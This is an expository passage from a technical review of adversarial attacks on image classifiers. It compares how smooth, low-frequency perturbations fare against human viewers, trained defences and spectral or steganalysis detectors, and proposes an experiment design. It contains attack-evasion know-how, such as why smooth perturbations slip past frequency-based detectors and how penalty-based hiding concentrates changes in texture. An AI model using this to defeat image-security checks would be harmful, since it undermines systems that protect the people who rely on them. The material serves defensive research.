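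Real photographs did not score well either, averaging 0.92 in the hue experiment, slightly below "probably real". People who know that some pictures are fake become suspicious of all of them, so a test without unaltered pictures would overstate how noticeable the attack is.

By these standards, the photograph studies above are too small. Suppose viewers would catch 50 per cent of the pictures from one attack and 40 per cent from another. A study would need about 385 independent judgements of each attack to detect that difference 80 per cent of the time. Shaar and colleagues had about 400, but from only eight people. Judgements from the same person are not independent, since an unusually careful viewer would raise the detection rate across an eighth of the data, so the effective number is lower.

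### A test that varies only frequency

None of the photograph studies described so far varies only the frequency of a perturbation while keeping the fooling rate equal. Heng and colleagues matched L2 size instead of fooling rate. Wang, Feng and colleagues matched fooling rate, but their frequency limits also depended on the picture's content. Shaar and colleagues' smooth attack differed from the competing attacks in size, position and method.

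A test could isolate frequency by using one base attack on one set of photographs and changing only the DCT mask. It would need several bands, because the contrast sensitivity curve predicts that medium-sized patterns are the easiest to see. With only a "low" and a "high" band, either could turn out to be easier to see, depending on the cut-off. At 60 pixels per degree, reasonable bands would be below 1 cycle per degree, 1 to 4, 4 to 12, and above 12, plus an unrestricted version. The attack should limit the perturbation's L2 size rather than its largest pixel change, since taking the sign of the gradient puts energy into other bands.

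For each band, the researchers would then raise the strength until the attack fooled the target on the same share of pictures, for example 80 per cent. The perturbations would differ in size between bands, as they should, because needing a larger perturbation is a disadvantage of a band. Viewers should see the pictures on which the attack failed as well as those on which it succeeded. Otherwise a band that works only on easy pictures would look better than it is, as may have happened in the bottom row of Guo and colleagues' results. If no strength reaches the chosen share, as seems likely for the lowest band, that is also a finding.

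A viewing test needs a target network that is hard to fool, because white-box attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks often need to change pixel values by only a step or two, which nobody would see in any frequency band. Fazlija and colleagues chose a network trained on adversarial examples for a similar reason, so that attacks had to exceed the usual small limits. A transfer attack would also work, but it needs its own experiment, because the perturbation size required in each band depends on the attacker's access and the target's training.

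Two kinds of control picture would help. Untouched photographs show how often viewers report changes that aren't there. Photographs with random noise of the same size and spectrum as each perturbation show whether the frequency band explains the result, or whether the attack also puts its changes where people notice them more. The researchers should save every picture without compression and check that rounding to 8 bits has not removed the perturbation.

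The viewers' task determines which question the test answers:

- For visibility, people see the original and the altered picture side by side and say which two of three pictures are identical.
- For noticeability, they see one picture at a time and rate whether it is real or modified, as in Fazlija and colleagues' procedure.
- For suspicion, they see a single picture while doing something else, such as naming the object in it, and only afterwards answer an open question about whether anything looked odd. Each person can do this only once, since the question gives away the purpose, so this part needs far more people.

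All three tasks need a fixed viewing distance and no zooming, or a record of both. According to the previous section's calculation, going from 60 to 15 pixels per degree could change which is easier to notice, fine grain or a smooth pattern. The researchers should also analyse flat pictures such as skies separately from textured ones, because averaging the two could hide opposite results.

The competing views predict different results from such a test. If smoothness itself hides a perturbation, detection should fall steadily as the band moves towards lower frequencies. If contrast sensitivity determines how visible a perturbation is, detection should peak between about 1 and 6 cycles per degree and fall on both sides, unless the lowest band needs a perturbation so large that it is no longer harder to see. If masking matters most, the ranking of the bands by detectability should differ between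 skies and gravel.

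## Whether software detects smooth perturbations

Software can still stop a perturbation that people overlook. A defence removes the perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier, or makes the classifier less sensitive to it. A detector flags the picture as altered, whatever label the classifier gives it. A detector may still catch an attack that gets past a defence. For example, a low-frequency perturbation can survive JPEG compression but leave the picture with an unusual spectrum.

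### Defences that remove or resist the perturbation

Dabouei and colleagues tested SmoothFool against six defences on a ResNet-18 that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures. Three of the defences train the network on ordinary adversarial examples, and a fourth trains it on SmoothFool's own examples with a blur width of 1. The fifth, a learned denoiser, is a filter trained to remove perturbations. The sixth, MagNet, passes each picture through an autoencoder trained on unaltered pictures, which should move unusual inputs closer to natural ones. The table gives fooling rates in per cent, so lower is better for the defender. BIM is the repeated gradient attack, and the colour shift is Hosseini and Poovendran's.

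| Defence | BIM | DeepFool | Colour shift | SmoothFool, width 1 | Width 3 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on single-step examples | 32.6 | 15.6 | 64.5 | 58.6 | 70.7 | 78.0 |
| Training on PGD examples | 21.0 | 12.3 | 61.4 | 57.2 | 67.3 | 72.8 |
| Training on examples from several networks | 18.7 | 14.0 | 62.2 | 54.5 | 62.8 | 73.6 |
| Training on smooth examples | 22.8 | 37.2 | 21.0 | 11.5 | 42.9 | 53.4 |
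| MagNet | 10.7 | 8.9 | 25.1 | 46.4 | 65.5 | 52.6 |
| Learned denoiser | 9.3 | 11.2 | 46.9 | 43.7 | 57.2 | 66.2 |

With the denoiser, BIM fooled the network on 9.3 per cent of pictures, while the smoothest version of SmoothFool fooled it on 66.2 per cent. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that defended models were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones.

Some of SmoothFool's advantage probably comes from the size of its perturbations. By the published figures, its CIFAR-10 perturbations at width 2 were already about eight times as large as DeepFool's. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so a slight change to the picture can restore the original label. The table does not compare attacks at equal size.

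Dabouei and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the defence. An attacker who took the defence into account might exceed these figures with either kind of perturbation.

MagNet is the only defence that did better against width 5 than against width 3. Dabouei and colleagues attribute this to the larger perturbations that the wider blur requires, and suggest the colour shift did badly against MagNet because it takes pictures too far from natural ones. MagNet also has a component that rejects unusual inputs, but the table reports only fooling rates, so it does not show how many smooth examples that component would have flagged.

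Training on smooth examples of blur width 1 cut the fooling rate at that width to 11.5 per cent, compared with 54.5 to 58.6 per cent for the other three kinds of training. At width 5 it was still the best of the four, but the attack succeeded more than half the time. On a picture 32 pixels wide, a blur of width 1 halves the strength of waves about 5 pixels long, and a blur of width 5 halves that of waves about 27 pixels long, so the training examples probably contained little of the broadest patterns. The training also made the network more vulnerable to DeepFool, which succeeded more than twice as often as under any other defence. Dabouei and colleagues trained on only one blur width, so their results don't show whether a mixture of widths would protect against a wider range.

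Guo and colleagues tested the boundary attack on a ResNet-50 protected either by JPEG compression at quality 75 or by reducing every pixel value to 3 bits. Three bits allow 8 levels, about 36 steps apart, so a change of 8 steps moves only about two pixels in nine to a different level. The attack made no progress against either defence with ordinary noise, but low-frequency noise reduced the average root-mean-square change to about 8 steps after 30,000 queries. The defences still made the attack much slower. On the undefended network, the change to the median picture fell to that size after 1,128 queries.

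The attacker in this test did not know which transformation the model applied, but every query passed through it, so the search still adapted to the defence. SmoothFool had no such feedback. With either transformation, the operator gets no warning of an attack. But a service could watch for thousands of nearly identical pictures from one user, which might expose a query-based attack whatever the frequency of its perturbations.

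Diffusion purification, a more recent defence, adds random noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove the noise, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested it on three ImageNet networks. Their attacks changed the pixel values directly, or changed the strength or alignment of the waves that make up the picture. The perturbations were mostly high-frequency for a ResNet-50 and mostly low-to-middle-frequency for the transformer-based ViT-B and Swin-B. Purification improved accuracy on attacked pictures for all three networks, and helped the transformers most. On average, it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by between 5.6 and 8.6 per cent.

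The attacks in that study could use any frequency, so the result may not extend to purely low-frequency perturbations. Purification adds noise evenly across the spectrum. If an attacker confines a perturbation of fixed L2 size to the r = 1/8 band, its coefficients are typically eight times as strong as they would be across the full spectrum, so the noise hides them less well. The generator also has to preserve slow changes in brightness, because real photographs contain them.

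### What frequency-based detectors measure

Ordinary perturbations add energy at higher frequencies, where photographs have little, and many detectors look for this excess. *Automated Detection System for Adversarial Examples with High-Frequency Noises Sieve* (2019) assumes that most perturbations are high-frequency. *FeatureLens* (2025) also assumes that attacks amplify high frequencies, although it takes 51 measurements of each picture. Nine describe the spectrum, including the shares of energy in the low, middle and high bands, and most of the others describe changes in brightness between nearby pixels.

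Corbino's detector (*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, 2026) computes one number for each picture and flags the picture if that number exceeds a threshold. The number is roughly the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, divided by the sum of the squared pixel values, though Corbino uses more accurate formulas for the differences.

For example, a row of pixels from a gently shaded wall might have the values 100, 104, 108 and so on up to 128. The squared differences add up to 112. Adding the alternating row from the first section raises the sum to 1,776 and makes the ratio about 16 times as large. Adding the half cosine wave lowers the sum to 26, because the wave falls as the shading rises and so flattens it. Reversing the wave's sign would instead raise the sum to 276.

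In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) let the detector learn which frequencies matter. They took the Fourier transform of each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture and kept the strength of every wave. For each attack, they then trained a separate logistic regression, which weights the strengths and adds them up, to tell attacked pictures from their originals.

The next table gives their results. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, with equal numbers of altered and unaltered pictures. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a random altered picture than to a random unaltered one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

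| Attack | Altered pictures flagged | Unaltered pictures flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.5% | 2.3% | 99.7% |
| BIM | 93.5% | 6.5% | 97.8% |
| PGD | 93.3% | 6.2% | 97.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 51.0% | 42% | 56.1% |

DeepFool was nearly as hard to detect as Carlini–Wagner, with an AUC of 60.9 per cent. Both attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, while the other three had a budget of about 8/255. Shah, Khakhi and colleagues (2021) report a similar gap in *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*. Their detector was 99 per cent accurate on FGSM and PGD but only 50 per cent accurate on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, although the first figure is for CIFAR-10 and the second for ImageNet. A small perturbation can therefore escape a spectral detector even if it isn't smooth. Smooth perturbations usually have to be larger,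 which may cancel some of the benefit of being smooth.

### Whether smooth perturbations escape these detectors

Corbino included a smooth pattern for comparison. On one photograph of peppers, with a budget of 16/255, FGSM raised the ratio to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its original value, and PGD roughly doubled it. A smooth wave of the same maximum height changed the ratio by less than 1 per cent.

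The wave was a control rather than an attack, and it was broad, with two cycles across the picture in each direction. A wave's contribution to the ratio grows with the square of its frequency, so waves 16 pixels long, at the edge of the r = 1/8 band, would add about 50 times as much. One photograph is also too few to estimate detection or false-alarm rates. Photographs differ in how much fine detail they contain, so an unaltered photograph of gravel might have a higher ratio than an attacked photograph of the sky.

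Harder and colleagues trained detectors on separate parts of the spectrum. Against BIM, the lowest quarter of the frequencies gave an AUC of 53.8 per cent, each of the two middle quarters about 98, and the highest quarter 59.0. They concluded that attacks mainly affect middle frequencies, but the result may instead reflect how they divided the spectrum. The Fourier transform of a picture lists most frequencies twice, the second time in reverse order, so if they divided the list without rearranging it, the first and last quarters both contain low frequencies.

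On either reading, low frequencies were almost no help in detecting BIM. But a smooth attack puts nearly all of its energy at low frequencies, while BIM puts only part of its energy there. How easily software can detect a smooth attack depends on how strong the attack is relative to the picture's own low-frequency content.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the difference. Suppose that the strength of a photograph's waves falls in inverse proportion to frequency, that the waves vary independently, and that the detector has an accurate expected value for the energy of each. Let p be the typical strength of the perturbation in one wave and s the typical strength of the photograph in the same wave. With n waves, the evidence of tampering is proportional to

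(p² / s²) · √n.

Confining a perturbation of fixed L2 size to the r = 1/8 band, instead of spreading it over the full spectrum, makes p eight times as large and s about eight times as large, so p²/s² hardly changes. But n falls to 1/64, which cuts the evidence to an eighth. If the smooth perturbation has to be 1.6 times as large to fool the model, as in Guo and colleagues' white-box test, p² rises by a factor of 2.6, and the evidence is about a third of what it would be for grain.

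By this estimate, smoothness makes detection harder but not impossible, and a strong smooth perturbation could be easier to detect than a faint grainy one. Low frequencies may hide a perturbation better than the estimate suggests, because their strength varies greatly with the photograph's content.

Citing earlier work, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023) write in *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* that detectors based on high-frequency clues were inaccurate against low-frequency attacks. Their own detector measures patterns whose frequency and position can both vary. A secret key selects the patterns, so an attacker cannot easily tell which ones to avoid.

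They expect perturbations to differ from photographs in frequency and position because typical attacks don't control either one. That reasoning is weaker for the attacks in this debate, because low-frequency attacks control the frequencies and image-guided attacks control where the perturbation varies.

### Whether retraining would help

The evidence on retraining is indirect. Harder and colleagues found that a detector trained on any one of FGSM, BIM and PGD also worked on the other two, with an AUC of at least 97.3 per cent. But all three attacks use the sign of the gradient and leave similar grain, so this is little evidence that a detector trained on grainy perturbations would work on smooth ones. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), detectors trained on a repeated gradient attack worked relatively well on DeepFool, but those trained on DeepFool did not work well on other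 attacks. Detectors trained on large perturbations also did poorly on small ones.

Harder and colleagues' detectors for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner did little better than guessing, even though they were trained on examples of those attacks. More training examples will not help if a detector's measurements contain almost no trace of the perturbation. Smooth perturbations are larger, which could give a retrained detector more signal.

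Dabouei and colleagues made a classifier more resistant to attack by training it on smooth adversarial examples. They did not build a detector, but their result suggests that one could also learn from such examples. The classifier lost much of its protection as the blur widened, however, and a detector retrained on one degree of smoothness might have the same weakness.

Detectors that monitor the network's internal responses may depend less on the perturbation's own frequencies. Harder and colleagues' second method applies the Fourier transform to the outputs of intermediate layers. Using the alignment of the waves in these outputs, it reached an AUC of 92.2 per cent on DeepFool and 93.3 per cent on Carlini–Wagner. When it used the strengths of the waves instead, detection of DeepFool rose from 62.1 per cent with only the earliest layers to 94.8 per cent with only the latest. A smooth perturbation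 must also change the outputs of later layers to change the label, so this approach looks more promising against smooth attacks, though Harder and colleagues did not test it on any.

### Evidence too faint to see

Zhang and colleagues could not see their image-guided perturbation even after magnifying the picture, but they caution that an algorithm might still find statistical evidence of it. A program can combine thousands of differences that are each too small to see. Suppose the natural noise on a wall has a standard deviation of 3 steps, and an attacker adds independent grain with a standard deviation of 1. The variance rises from 9 to 10, or 11 per cent. Over 10,000 pixels, a program can estimate the variance to within about 1.4 per cent. The change is nearly eight times that error, so the program could detect it if it had a reliable figure for the wall's natural noise.

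Steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in pictures, uses evidence of this kind. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) reports that enhanced steganalysis accurately detected several attacks, including Carlini–Wagner. In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) agree that a barely visible perturbation can be statistically detectable, but they also used message-hiding techniques to make perturbations harder to detect.

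These techniques assign a penalty to every possible change and look for a set of changes with a low total penalty that still fools the classifier. In one of them, a change of ℓ steps has a penalty of ℓ²/σ², where σ² is the variance of the fine detail at that pixel. A change of 2 steps has a penalty of 4 where σ is 1 but only 0.04 where σ is 10, so the perturbation concentrates in textured areas. Another technique divides the penalty by nine if a change goes in the same direction as the changes around it, which favours locally smooth patterns. Bonnet and colleagues concluded that the tools of this field help the attacker more than the defender. Their work suggests that texture can hide a perturbation from software as well as from people, and that some local smoothness may also help. They did not test broad shading.

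False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is adversarial and a detector performs as well as Harder and colleagues' did on BIM. Out of 100,000 pictures, it would catch about 94 of the 100 adversarial ones and wrongly flag about 6,500 harmless ones. Smooth perturbations could make the problem worse, because a detector that responds to faint smooth changes may also respond to the shadows, uneven exposure and colour edits in ordinary photographs. A fair test of a retrained detector would also measure how many harmless pictures with edited lighting and colour it flags.
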